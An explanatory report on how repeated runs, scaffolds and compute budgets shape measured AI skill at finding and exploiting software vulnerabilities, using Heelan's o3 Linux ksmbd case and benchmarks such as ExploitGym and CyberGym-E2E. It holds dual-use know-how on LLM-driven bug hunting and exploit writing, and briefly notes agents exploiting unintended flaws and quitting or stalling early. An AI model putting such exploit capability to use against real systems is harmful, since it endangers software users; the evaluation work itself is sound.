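# Repeated Runs, Scaffolding and Compute Budgets in AI Vulnerability Discovery, Compared with Fixed-Budget Benchmarks

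## Finding software vulnerabilities with language models

Vulnerability discovery is the search for software flaws that an attacker could use to steal data, alter it or take a system down. Human experts search by reading code, while programs called fuzzers feed a target millions of random inputs and watch for crashes. Since 2024, large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have also been used. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK*, a preprint from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two universities, that in 2024 the models mostly carried out single steps in pipelines that people had designed, but by mid-2025 some systems were finding real vulnerabilities without human help during the process.

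The number of published vulnerability records has grown over the same period. Lbath and colleagues counted 39,638 new records from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Nobody yet knows how much of that rise language models caused. Between 2.4 and 2.8 percent of the 2026 records credit an AI system, but most records name no tool at all, so the true share is probably higher.

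Evidence about what a particular model can do comes from searches of real software and from benchmarks. Companies and independent researchers run the searches and report what the models find, often after hundreds or thousands of attempts. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, usually allow one attempt or a few, each with a capped budget.

### Vulnerabilities, zero-days and CVE numbers

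A vulnerability is a bug, or programming mistake, with security consequences. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define it as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Drawing a window in the wrong place is therefore a bug but not a vulnerability. The rules count conditions that cause harm only in combination as one vulnerability, and distinguish separate flaws by whether developers could fix them independently. A tally of "bugs found" that ignores these rules can be too high, because reports from many runs may describe the same flaw in different words.

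A zero-day is a previously unknown vulnerability. NIST's glossary entry *zero day attack* applies the term to attacks that exploit such a flaw. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a report by the AI company Anthropic on its own model, uses the term for the flaw itself. It calls a known flaw an N-day when many users have yet to install the fix.

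Once a vulnerability becomes public, it usually gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. The CVE Program's *About CVE Records* gives the example CVE-2014-12345, in which a year is followed by a sequence of four or more digits. Each number identifies one specific vulnerability and has a record with a short description. The CVE Program's *Terminology* calls the term "CVE" ambiguous because people use it for the number, the record, the whole list and the program. Authorized organizations assign the numbers, and many of them make the affected software. A CVE number therefore shows that such an organization accepted the flaw as a vulnerability, but not that the flaw is severe or that anyone has exploited it. Because the catalog covers disclosed vulnerabilities, the number of records lags behind the number of vulnerabilities already found.

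### A use-after-free in plain words

Much of the software that models have searched is written in C or C++, which leave memory management to the programmer. Mistakes in managing memory are called memory-safety bugs, and one common kind is the use-after-free.

MITRE's *CWE-416*, the entry for this flaw in a public catalog of software weaknesses, gives an example a few lines long. A program reserves a block of memory and keeps a pointer to it, which stores the block's address. An error occurs, so the program frees the block for other uses and sets a flag to mark that the operation failed. Later code checks the flag and logs the error, passing the old pointer to the logging function, but by then the block may hold different data.

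The effect depends on the block's new contents. The program may crash or print private data. If it writes through the old pointer, it corrupts whatever now occupies the block. At worst, an attacker who can influence the block's contents can make the program run code they choose.

The line that frees the block and the line that writes to the log each look reasonable on their own. The fault is in the order of events, so a reader has to keep both lines in mind to see it. That is harder when two threads, parts of a program that run at the same time, share the memory. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) made public a use-after-free between threads that OpenAI's o3 model found in the Linux kernel's file-sharing server.

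Memory-safety bugs dominate the published searches partly for practical reasons. Carlini and colleagues give four: critical systems rely on C and C++; years of auditing have removed the easy bugs from that code, so the remaining ones make a hard test; a tool can easily confirm such bugs; and their own team knows the field. The tool, AddressSanitizer, adds checks to a program so that it halts with a report when it accesses memory incorrectly. MITRE notes that it can detect a bug only if some input reaches the faulty code. Other flaws, such as an error in the logic that decides who may log in, need not cause a crash. Success rates and costs from memory-safety searches may not apply to these flaws, which take longer to check.

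### Putting a model to work on code

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short pieces of words, numbers or symbols. In Heelan's tests, about 3,300 lines of kernel code came to roughly 27,000 tokens and 12,000 lines to roughly 100,000, or about eight tokens a line. At that rate, a project of a million lines would come to about eight million tokens.

A model's context window is the maximum amount of text, measured in tokens, that it can take into account at once. Heelan wrote in May 2025 that the ideal would be to give the model a whole repository and collect the results, but that this was impractical because context windows were too small and models did worse as the input grew. So a person or a program has to choose which code the model sees.

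The simplest way to use a model is a single query, which is the method Heelan used. The experimenter picks the code, adds a request, and gets back one written answer. The model cannot open another file to check a guess or run anything.

In an agent, the model writes a command, for instance to open a file or start the program under test. Software around the model executes the command and adds the output to the context, and the model writes its next command. Each such exchange is called a turn. In the searches that Carlini and colleagues describe, the agent worked in a sealed environment with the source code and a working copy of the program. It read code, formed a guess about a flaw, ran the program to test it, and repeated this until it reported either a bug with evidence or no bug. Lbath and colleagues reserve the word "agent" for systems that plan and run the whole task themselves, even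 if a person prepares the target or checks the results.

The scaffold, called a "harness" in many sources, is the software and instructions around the model that determine its input, give it tools, manage its memory and route its output. A single query needs hardly any scaffold, and its cost is easy to predict. An agent may stop after a few turns or run for hours, so whoever pays for it normally sets a run budget, which is a cap on tokens, turns, time or money.

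Two runs with the same input can end differently because the output is partly random. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one according to those probabilities and adds it to the input for the next step. A small early difference can cause one run to reach the faulty function and another to miss it. Agent runs diverge further because different commands return different material. When Heelan sent the same query a hundred times, a few answers described the flaw he was looking for, others described flaws that did not exist, and most reported no flaws. He finds it more useful to think of a model, like a fuzzer, as "sampling from a distribution" than to ask whether it understands code.

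A run is one independent attempt by a model at a task, from a fresh start to its final answer or cut-off. A campaign is all the runs made against one target, together with the selection and checking around them. The price of a run therefore means something different from the price of a campaign. Carlini and colleagues made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for a total of under $20,000. The runs produced several dozen findings, including a flaw that had been in the code for 27 years. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but they warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

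In those thousand runs, the scaffold steered each agent toward a different file to keep the agents from repeatedly finding the same bug. A large number of runs can mean more attempts at the same code or coverage of more code, and the total alone does not show which.

### Finding, rediscovering, reproducing and exploiting

Reports on "AI finding bugs" often run together four tasks of quite different difficulty.

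Finding unknown vulnerabilities is the task that makes the news. The model gets a body of code and no hint, and the experimenter does not know whether the code contains a vulnerability. Lbath and colleagues define discovery as reporting real vulnerabilities "without being pointed to a candidate". Reviewers can check every flaw the model reports, but nobody knows how many it missed. A field search can therefore measure the number of real findings and the share of reports that were correct, but not the share of existing bugs that the model found.

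In a rediscovery test, the experimenter already knows of a vulnerability, gives the model the code without mentioning it, and checks whether the model reports it. The experimenter can therefore count misses, and enough runs give an estimate of the per-run success rate, the probability that a single run finds the bug. However, the results can overstate the model's ability. If the bug was public before the model's training ended, the model may have memorized it, which is a large part of why Carlini and colleagues turned to zero-days. The experimenter's knowledge of the bug can also influence the set-up. Heelan, who tested o3 on a bug he had found himself, chose which code to provide by following function calls just deep enough to include everything the bug involved.

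When a model reproduces a vulnerability, it starts with a description of the flaw and has to produce an input that triggers it. This can still take skill, but somebody else has already found the flaw.

Exploiting a flaw means turning it into something an attacker wants, such as control of the machine. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, also from Anthropic, stress that an input which triggers a bug shows only that the bug is reachable. A model can be much better at finding bugs than at exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues report that an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced 112 bug reports for the Firefox browser, all of them genuine. But when they asked it to turn the bugs it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded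 181 times in a rerun of that experiment. Using exploit scores to judge how well the models find bugs would have badly underrated Opus 4.6.

Lbath and colleagues instead divide the field into discovering vulnerabilities, validating them, patching them and checking the patches, and they count a working exploit as one form of validation. This division suits a survey of which systems can do which tasks without human help. It is less suited to comparing success rates, because it groups exploiting a vulnerability with other ways of validating it, and the Firefox figures show very different success rates for the two.

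From here on, "discovery" means finding a vulnerability, whether new or previously known, when the model has no pointer to it. It does not include reproducing or exploiting a vulnerability. Results on bugs the experimenter already knew about are labeled "rediscovery".

### Field campaigns and benchmark runs

The OpenBSD search is a fair example of a field campaign. For benchmarks, Cheng and colleagues describe two recent tests of exploit writing, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The verifier in the fourth row is whatever procedure separates real results from false ones.

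| | Field campaign | Benchmark run |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | Hundreds or thousands; about 1,000 on OpenBSD | One or a few per task; three for each prompt variant in ExploitBench |
| Run budget | Up to whoever pays; under $20 a run on average on OpenBSD | A fixed cap: 300 turns in ExploitBench, two hours in ExploitGym |
| Scaffold | Fitted to the search: ranks files, spreads runs across them, filters reports | Stock: one harness for all models, or the one each developer recommends |
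| Verifier | Crash detection where possible, a second pass by the model, then human experts | Automatic scoring against a known flaw |
| Information given | Source code and a working program, no hint of a flaw | The flaw itself: its patch in ExploitBench, a description and a triggering input in ExploitGym |

In the first three rows, the field campaign has the advantage, with more attempts, looser spending limits and a scaffold built for the job. In these benchmarks, however, the model has more information because it is given the location of the flaw. The tasks also differ, since a zero-day count measures finding vulnerabilities and an ExploitGym score measures exploiting them, so adjusting for budget won't make the two results comparable.

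The differences in the table also do not always occur together. Heelan used a hundred runs with no tools. Anthropic's internal test on open-source projects, which Carlini and colleagues also report, covered roughly 7,000 entry points into the code but gave each only one run. Mixed cases like these let researchers examine some of the differences one at a time.

Lbath and colleagues treat benchmark scores as secondary evidence, arguing that success on prepared targets does not establish what a system has achieved on real software. The scores could be wrong in either direction. A benchmark could overstate a model's ability in the field if it supplies the flaw or uses flaws the model may remember. It could also understate that ability by stopping each run early and allowing only three tries. The claim at issue is that, on balance, standard benchmark scores understate what users can achieve if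 they have the money for many long runs and the skill to build a scaffold and check its output. The questions are whether that claim is true and how much of the difference comes from the number of runs, the compute behind each one, the scaffold, the checking and the information given.

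## The Linux SMB server bug that o3 found in 2025

Heelan's May 2025 experiment is a good first case because little in it varied. He sent o3 the same query a hundred times, then a longer query a hundred times, and counted how often the answers described a bug he already knew about. o3 also reported one that was new to him.

The target was ksmbd, a file-sharing server inside the Linux kernel that uses the SMB3 network protocol. Heelan had been auditing it by hand, partly as a break from building language-model tools. When OpenAI released o3, he used the bugs he had found as a quick test of the model.

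### A known bug in 3,300 lines

The first bug, CVE-2025-37778, is a use-after-free in the code that handles logins through Kerberos, an authentication system. Under some conditions the server frees its record of the user, fails to replace it, and later uses the freed record. To see this, a reader has to follow the code through several functions but needs little knowledge of the rest of the kernel. Heelan estimated that he could explain it to a colleague in ten minutes.

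He wanted to know how o3 would perform in an automated bug-finding system, so he chose code by a rule that such a system could follow. He took the handler for one SMB command, "session setup", and added the functions it calls, the functions those call, and so on to a depth of three. He also included the code that receives a request, picks a handler for it and closes the connection afterwards. Without that code, o3 would have had to guess how the server sets up its data, which he expected to produce more false reports. The input was about 3,300 lines, or 27,000 tokens.

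o3 found the bug in 8 of the 100 runs. In another 66 it concluded that the code had no bug, and Heelan classed the remaining 28 reports as false. These figures add up to 102, which he does not explain. He counts runs in the first two cases and reports in the third, so perhaps a few runs produced more than one report. Taking the figures as they stand, 8 of 36 reports were correct, or one for every three and a half false ones.

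Heelan also tried two Anthropic models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the bug in 3 of 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none. He describes o3 as a two- to threefold improvement over Sonnet 3.7, but the counts are too small to establish that. If the two models had the same success rate, a gap at least this wide would appear by chance about one time in five.

The settings may also have favored o3. In the discussion thread *I used o3 to find a remote zeroday in the Linux SMB*, a commenter, KTibow, guessed that Heelan had run Claude without letting it reason before answering. KTibow based this on Heelan's remark that Sonnet 3.7's reports read like a stream of thought. Heelan does not state the setting in his post.

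### The same search in 12,000 lines

For the second test, Heelan gave o3 the handlers for all the SMB commands at once. If this worked, someone could build a simpler system that handed over entire files instead of one handler at a time. The handlers fill a file of about 9,000 lines, and the code for managing connections and passing requests to handlers brought the total to about 12,000 lines, or 100,000 tokens. In 100 runs, o3 found the Kerberos bug once.

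The table adds a 95 percent confidence interval to each count, calculated with the exact binomial method. The interval is the range of per-run success rates reasonably compatible with that count.

| Model | Input | Runs | Runs that found the known bug | 95% interval for the per-run success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3,300 lines | 100 | 8 | 3.5–15% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 3,300 lines | 100 | 3 | 0.6–8.5% |
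| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 3,300 lines | 100 | 0 | 0–3.6% |
| o3 | 12,000 lines | 100 | 1 | 0.03–5.4% |

The two intervals for o3 overlap slightly, but chance probably does not explain the drop from 8 successes to 1. If the success rates were equal, a gap that wide would appear only 3 or 4 percent of the time. The size of the drop is much less certain, since a single success could come from a true rate of 3 percent or 0.1 percent.

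Input length may not be the only cause. Heelan does not say that the longer input included functions to a call depth of three, as the earlier one did, so o3 may have lacked some of the supporting code. The longer input also contained more code that o3 could flag, including at least one other real bug.

In the first test, o3 processed about 340,000 input tokens for each success (2.7 million tokens for eight successes). In the second, it processed about 10 million for its only success, roughly thirty times as many. On these figures, going through the server handler by handler would use less input per success than giving o3 the whole file, unless there were more than about thirty handlers of similar size. This estimate is uncertain because the second test had only one success.

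The intervals also account only for chance variation between runs on this one bug. Another bug in the same server could have a very different success rate. Heelan planned a later post on how o3 did across all the bugs he had found in ksmbd, but the 2025 archive of his blog does not contain one.

### The bug he did not know about

In the output of the other runs on the longer input, Heelan came across a report of a similar flaw, later designated CVE-2025-37899, in the code that logs a user off. SMB allows two connections to share a session. If a user logs off on one connection while the server is still working on a request from the other, one thread can free the user's record while another thread is using it.

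An outside source, Intruder's tracking page *CVE-2025-37899* (2025), supports the finding. It dates the vulnerability's publication to May 20, two days before Heelan's post, and describes the flaw as already resolved in the kernel. Heelan's post does not include a crash or a working exploit, so the evidence that the bug is real is his reading of the code and the kernel developers' fix. There is less evidence for o3's further claim that an attacker could use the bug to run code inside the kernel.

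The report also showed Heelan that his proposed fix for the Kerberos bug, clearing the pointer after freeing the record, was inadequate. The logoff code already did that and was still vulnerable, because another thread could use the record between the two steps. When he reread the reports from the first test, he found that some proposed the same fix and others explained why it was inadequate. He concluded that he would "in theory" have done a better job with o3, but that with so many false reports he might not have read each one carefully enough to notice the problem.

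It is unclear how many runs reported the new bug. Heelan mentions "a report" and puts the ratio of signal to noise at about 1:50, but he does not say what he is counting. If one run reported the old bug and another the new one, 100 runs would give about that ratio, but this is a guess because he does not give the number of false reports in the second test.

People retelling Heelan's post have turned the ratio into firmer numbers. The programmer Simon Willison, summarizing the post on his weblog, wrote that o3 found the new bug in 1 of the 100 runs. A message from the Telegram channel linkersec, included in the vulnerability database of CIRCL (2025), a computer-security center in Luxembourg, gives the figure as about 1 run in 50. The confidence interval is 0.03 to 5.4 percent for one success in 100 and 0.2 to 7 percent for two, so the small sample creates more uncertainty than the disagreement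 between the two figures.

Either count probably overstates how well o3 finds bugs of this kind. Heelan chose the Kerberos bug before he ran the test, but he learned of the logoff bug only because a run happened to report it. If o3 missed other bugs in the code that it was equally likely to find, nobody would have counted those misses.

### What Heelan supplied

People often describe the experiment as the work of an AI agent or of o3 alone. An IBM article groups it with Google's Big Sleep agent and the autonomous systems in a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and says that independent researchers "replicated similar results", though it also mentions that Heelan used only the model's programming interface. Several social media posts on Intruder's page credit o3 with finding the bug independently.

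Heelan gave o3 no tools and did not run it as an agent. The only software around the model was a loop that sent the query and saved the answer. He did by hand much of what a scaffold does in a larger campaign, and he contributed knowledge that a scaffold would not have supplied.

Some of this is clearly elicitation, meaning anything done to get a model to show what it can do, short of training a new one. Repeating the query and writing the prompt both count. Heelan gave o3 a short overview of ksmbd and its threat model (who might attack the server and from where). He also pressed the model to report nothing rather than report a bug that did not exist. He had not run enough tests to know whether any of this helped, and he likened his instructions to "saying a prayer". Better instructions might have raised the success rate.

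Choosing the code to show the model also counts as elicitation, but in the first test Heelan used his knowledge of the Kerberos bug to set the call depth. A user who did not know about the bug would have had to guess the depth or try several. Heelan did not know about the logoff bug when he gave the model all the handlers, so he could not have tailored the code to it.

He also told o3 to look for use-after-free bugs, which narrowed the search. The instruction was partly elicitation and partly information about the answer. Someone looking for any kind of vulnerability could send a separate query for each kind, but would also pay for the queries that named the wrong kind.

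The choice of ksmbd belongs to the campaign more than to elicitation, since it changes the odds that there is a bug to find but not what o3 can do with a given piece of code. Heelan had already found bugs in this server, including one involving the same user record. A reader who commented on his post thought it unsurprising that the new bug closely resembled the one he was testing for. The two bugs are indeed similar, which makes the result weaker evidence that o3 can find unrelated bugs.

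Heelan verified o3's output by reading it himself. This did not improve o3's answers, but without it the description of the logoff bug would have stayed in a saved file among many wrong ones. He knew the code well, which must have made the sorting faster. A less experienced user with the same budget could have received the same report and dismissed it.

Readers of Heelan's post raised two objections on the discussion site Lobsters. A user named river compared the experiment to adjusting a prompt until a model gives an answer the questioner already knows. This objection has some force against the first test because of the call depth, although Heelan does not report adjusting the prompt to improve his score. It does not explain the logoff bug, which he learned of from o3. Another user, grayhatter, thought "find" was a loose word for a success rate of 8 percent. That is fair if someone can run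 the model only once, but with a hundred runs the harder problem is recognizing the eight correct reports.

### What a one-run benchmark would have reported

If a benchmark had included the Kerberos bug and given o3 one run on the shorter input, the chance of failure would have been 92 percent, by Heelan's estimate of an 8 percent success rate. On the longer input, it would have been about 99 percent. Three runs on the shorter input, the number that ExploitBench makes for each prompt variant, would have given o3 about a 22 percent chance of at least one success.

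A single run would also have hidden most differences between models. If o3, Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 3.5 had each had one run on the shorter input, the chance that all three would fail would have been about 89 percent. In that case, the benchmark would have shown no difference between o3, which found the bug in about one in twelve runs, and Sonnet 3.5, which missed it in all 100.

Automatic scoring could also have hidden the new bug, because a scorer that checked only for the Kerberos bug would have marked a correct description of the logoff bug as a false report. More runs would not have fixed this, since the answer key would still have been incomplete. Heelan noticed the new bug only because he read reports that did not match the Kerberos bug he was looking for.

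A score of zero can accurately describe one run, but it would mislead a reader who took it to mean that o3 could not find the bug at all with the same code and prompt and no better scaffold.

### What it cost

Heelan does not give a cost. An IBM article puts the cost of "the full campaign of one hundred runs" at about $116 and the cost of any single run at a few dollars. These figures are inconsistent, since $116 divided by 100 is $1.16. The article gives no source for either figure, so the $116 is unconfirmed.

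Even if the figure is right, it is only a price for querying o3, well below the budget for the whole campaign. Heelan ran o3 200 times, on inputs of very different lengths, and the two Claude models another 200 times. The figure also excludes the hours he spent choosing the code and reading the reports, and the earlier audit in which he learned how ksmbd works.

### A later attempt with GPT-5

Later in the summer of 2025, a developer who publishes as noperator tried in *slice* to find the Kerberos bug again, this time consistently and without knowing the code beforehand, using a newer model and a scaffold. noperator kept some of Heelan's conditions, including searching for use-after-free bugs, limiting the call depth to three and giving the model no tools or agents.

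The scaffold began with CodeQL, a program from GitHub that searches source code for patterns without running it. CodeQL searched all of ksmbd, about 26,400 lines, and flagged 1,722 places where the code might use memory after freeing it. Limiting the call depth reduced these to 217. A small model, GPT-5 mini, then checked whether each was plausible and kept nine. The larger GPT-5 examined the nine in detail and kept only the Kerberos bug.

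The system found the bug in all ten consecutive runs, at an average cost of $3.35 a run. The 95 percent confidence interval for its detection rate is 69 to 100 percent, far above any rate in Heelan's tests. One run also returned a second report, which noperator had not yet reviewed.

A run here involves much more work than one in Heelan's experiment. Each of noperator's runs made about 226 calls to a model, more than all of Heelan's o3 queries together. But the calls were short, so a run used only about 424,000 tokens of input, close to the 340,000 or so that o3 needed for each success on the shorter input. By this measure the newer system was hardly more efficient, but it covered the whole server, and every run found the bug with almost no false reports.

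It is hard to tell what caused the improvement, because noperator changed the model and the scaffold together and does not report testing GPT-5 on Heelan's original query, which would have helped to separate their effects. noperator also knew which bug the system had to find. CodeQL's built-in searches missed it, so noperator wrote a broader one that included it.

The scaffold may also have excluded the logoff bug, which is not among the results that noperator confirms. The system looked for places where function calls link the code that frees the memory to the code that uses it, but the logoff bug arises between two threads that need no such link. A filter of this kind would probably discard the bug before it reached GPT-5. Heelan's cruder method, which gave the model the whole file and had a person read the answers, could catch a bug that nobody had designed the search to find.

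In January 2026, Heelan reported in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* that an agent he had built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had found an unknown vulnerability in QuickJS, a small program for running JavaScript. The post is mainly about exploiting the flaw and gives no success rate for finding it, so it can't be used to update the 8 percent figure. He argues that tests on old vulnerabilities or synthetic data are weak evidence of whether a model can find and exploit new vulnerabilities in difficult targets. He asks AI companies to run models on real software with very large token budgets and publish the results, even if the models find nothing.

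## What a fixed-budget benchmark score measures

Most published scores on security tasks come from tests with far smaller budgets than Heelan asks for. These tests use standard elicitation, meaning a benchmark's usual protocol of a stock scaffold not adapted to the target, a fixed prompt, one or a few runs per task, and a modest run budget. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score under this protocol and its score on the same tasks under a stronger one, such as one with longer runs.

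A score obtained this way has a fairly narrow meaning. Let p be the per-run success rate on a given task with that scaffold, prompt and budget. If a benchmark has N tasks and makes one run on each, its expected score is the average of the N rates:

expected score = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 of 898 tasks, or 17.5 percent. With so many tasks, chance variation between runs moves the figure by only about 2.5 points in either direction. But one run per task cannot distinguish between very different models that have the same average. One model might solve the same 17.5 percent of the tasks every time and never solve the others, so more runs would solve no more tasks. Another might have a 17.5 percent chance on every task, and ten runs on each would then solve about 85 percent of them.

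### The protocols of five benchmarks

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can reproduce a known flaw from a short description. In *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), the agent gets no description and must find a flaw, trigger it and fix it. *ExploitGym* and *ExploitBench* start from a known flaw and require a working exploit. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses only flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine.

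In *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the agent has to write an input that makes a program take a particular branch deep in its code. The tasks need not involve a vulnerability, but they test one of the skills needed to find a memory-safety bug, and software can check the answers exactly.

| Benchmark | Task | Information given | Runs per task | Run budget | Scaffold | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
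| CyberGym (1,507 tasks) | Reproduce a known flaw | Source code, description, working program | One, judging by the cost | 100 turns; about $2 on average | OpenHands in the main test | Input crashes the old version but not the fixed one |
| CyberGym-E2E (920 tasks) | Find, trigger and fix a flaw | Source code and build environment | One | $10 and 90 minutes | Developers' own coding agents; OpenHands in one test | Any crash that the agent's patch removes without breaking the program's tests |
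| ExploitGym (898 tasks) | Exploit a known flaw | Source code, description, triggering input | One | Two hours | A recommended coding agent for each model | Agent obtains a secret by way of the intended flaw |
| ExploitBench (41 tasks) | Exploit a known flaw in V8 | Source code, description, patch | Three per prompt variant | 300 turns | The same runner for all models | 16 automatic checks; best of three runs |
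| SWE-Test (60 tasks) | Reach a chosen branch | Source code and the branch; progress scores in one mode | One | 24 hours | Stock coding agents | Execution takes the branch |

The cost of testing suggests that each model gets one run per task on CyberGym. Wang and colleagues put that cost at about $3,000 for the whole benchmark, or $2 a task, which matches the average price of a single run.

It is also somewhat unclear what information agents received in CyberGym-E2E. Shi and colleagues state that the agent receives only the code and the build environment, but they also describe successful agents as starting from the "vulnerability description". If some runs included a description, their results would be weaker evidence of agents' ability to discover vulnerabilities.

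ExploitBench is the only one of the five whose main score combines several runs, crediting a model with everything it achieved on a flaw in any of three runs. Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws, but for the median flaw among those 18, it succeeded in only two of the three runs. If that rate was typical, one run per flaw would have achieved full code execution on about 12 flaws.

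The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) caps the number of tokens instead. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks how long a security task models can complete on their own in a suite of narrow tests. According to Security Boulevard's *Beyond Moore’s Law* (2026), AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task and measures the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. It allows up to 100 million tokens in its simulated company networks.

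Recent models solve nearly all of the longest tasks in the narrow suite, which AISI estimates would take a skilled person 12 hours. Once a model solves almost everything under the cap, a larger budget can raise its score only slightly, and measuring further progress requires harder tasks.

### ExploitGym in detail

ExploitGym contains 898 vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. All have published patches, but the agent does not see them by default. Within the two hours, it must use the given vulnerability to run unauthorized code on a separate target, which it can probe repeatedly and reset. It proves success by submitting a flag, a secret string that it can read only by running code with privileges it should not have.

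A captured flag counts as a success only if another model, acting as a judge, finds from the record of the run that the exploit used the supplied flaw. The main test switches off standard defenses, such as the random placement of a program's memory. Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful tasks with the defenses on.

| Model | Flags captured by any route | Successes through the intended flaw | Successes repeated with standard defenses on |
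|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |

Mythos Preview's lead is larger when the score counts only successes through the intended flaw than when it counts every captured flag. It captured 8 percent more flags than GPT-5.5 but had 31 percent more successes through the intended flaw. It captured about six times as many flags as Opus 4.6 and had more than ten times as many such successes.

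Wang and colleagues prefer the stricter count because it compares models on the same flaws and helps defenders judge how serious a particular flaw is, but an attacker would not care which flaw worked. The excluded captures also contain some evidence of discovery. In most of those that Wang and colleagues inspected, the agent came across a more useful flaw near the one it was studying. In a few, it decided the supplied flaw was unusable and searched the program for another. However, the targets are old versions of public software, so an agent may already have known some of these other flaws.

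The judge introduces a small error. Wang and colleagues compared two judges with human reviewers on 58 runs. The GPT-5.5 judge agreed with the reviewers every time, while the Opus 4.6 judge wrongly accepted two of the 28 exploits that used an unrelated flaw. Only the Opus 4.6 judge scored the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 runs. At the same error rate, perhaps five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes should not count, which would still leave it well ahead of GPT-5.5.

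The prompts were not entirely uniform either. Cheng and colleagues write that all models had identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues say that Mythos Preview received an additional file of instructions, without saying how much it helped.

GPT-5.5 reached the time limit on 36 percent of the tasks and Mythos Preview on 24 percent. If none of those runs had captured a flag, timeouts account for nearly half of GPT-5.5's unsuccessful runs and about a third of Mythos Preview's. Based on the reported figures, Mythos Preview's other unsuccessful runs lasted about 109 minutes on average, so many of them must also have ended close to the limit.

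Wang and colleagues also tested Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 with a six-hour limit. Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes within half an hour and then made almost no progress. Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours, with no clear plateau. The two-hour test therefore measured close to the most Opus 4.6 could do in one run, but it stopped Mythos Preview while it was still improving. With more time, the gap between them would have been wider than 157 to 15.

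Together, the models solved about 190 different tasks in the two-hour tests, and the six-hour runs brought the total to 239. The longer runs also gave the two Claude models another attempt at each task, so the extra time may not account for all 49 additional successes.

Some of the drop in successes with defenses on may be due to chance, because an exploit that worked once can fail in a second run under the same conditions. Still, Mythos Preview fell from 157 successes to 45 and Opus 4.6 from 15 to none, so switching off the defenses probably raised the main scores by a large factor.

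### Why evaluators cap runs

One reason is cost. An average GPT-5.5 run in ExploitGym cost about $35, so a single pass through all 898 tasks cost roughly $31,000. Ten runs per task would cost over $300,000 for one model, even without a longer time limit.

A cap also lets evaluators compare models on equal terms, but the comparison depends on what they cap. Shi and colleagues chose a $10 limit for CyberGym-E2E to compare models fairly. They also tested smaller limits on the first 615 tasks. At $2 a task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 5.5 percent of them, while the more expensive Claude Opus 4.5 solved only 2.0 percent. At $10, Opus 4.5 solved 19.2 percent and Sonnet 4.5 solved 10.6 percent. With no cost limit but at most 90 minutes a task, Opus 4.5 reached 34.1 percent.

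The choice of limit also mattered for newer models. On the full set of 920 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 37.9 percent at $10 a task, compared with 65.9 percent for GPT-5.4. Without the cost limit, Opus 4.6 solved 62.6 percent. GPT-5.4 was clearly the better choice at $10 a task, but the $10 score greatly underestimated what Opus 4.6 could do.

Lee and Brumley limit turns because they think cost and time limits mix a model's ability with its provider's prices and speed. They cite ExploitGym, where the number of turns under the two-hour limit varied about eightfold between models. That spread matches the gap between GPT-5.4, which averaged 444 model calls per task, and Claude Opus 4.7, which averaged 54, but much of it arose because Opus 4.7 typically gave up after 14 minutes. The fastest model made only about 2.6 times as many calls per minute as the slowest.

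GPT-5.5 made almost twice as many calls as Mythos Preview in the same number of minutes, which is a large difference for a test with a time limit. Limiting turns instead removes this problem but creates a smaller one. Lee and Brumley found that the amount of text a model produces per turn varies about threefold, and a model that does more in each turn gets more out of 300 turns.

Evaluators could also defend low token limits by pointing to models that stopped improving early. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint testing exercise, most successes came within 2.5 million tokens, and doubling the limit to 5 million added almost nothing. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, one model ran out of tokens in only 19 percent of its failures at the lower limit. The exercise estimated success rates under smaller limits from records of agent runs, which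 saves money but assumes that a model would behave the same way under a tighter limit.

Those results do not justify the same cap for later models. AISI and the security company Irregular found that much larger budgets substantially improved results on their own tests, and The Decoder, reporting on AISI's work, says newer models gain more than older ones. If an evaluator keeps the cap at a level where older models stopped improving, the scores increasingly understate what newer models can do.

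### What a failed run can mean

A run may fail because the model cannot solve the task or because the evaluator stops it too soon. The second cause was common for Opus 4.5 in CyberGym-E2E, where the $10 limit ended more than half of its runs.

In ExploitBench, the limit seems to have mattered less for the eight publicly available models. Lee and Brumley found that the turn at which these models got stuck varied widely and did not cluster near the 300-turn limit. More turns alone would probably have made little difference to many of those runs.

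An agent can also stop before it has used its full budget. In ExploitGym, Opus 4.7 often decided early that a flaw was not exploitable, and it succeeded 7 times, compared with 15 for the older Opus 4.6. In CyberGym, OpenAI's o4-mini often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, but the test had no user to reply. The protocol counts these runs as failures, but a person or scaffold that told the model to continue might have got better results.

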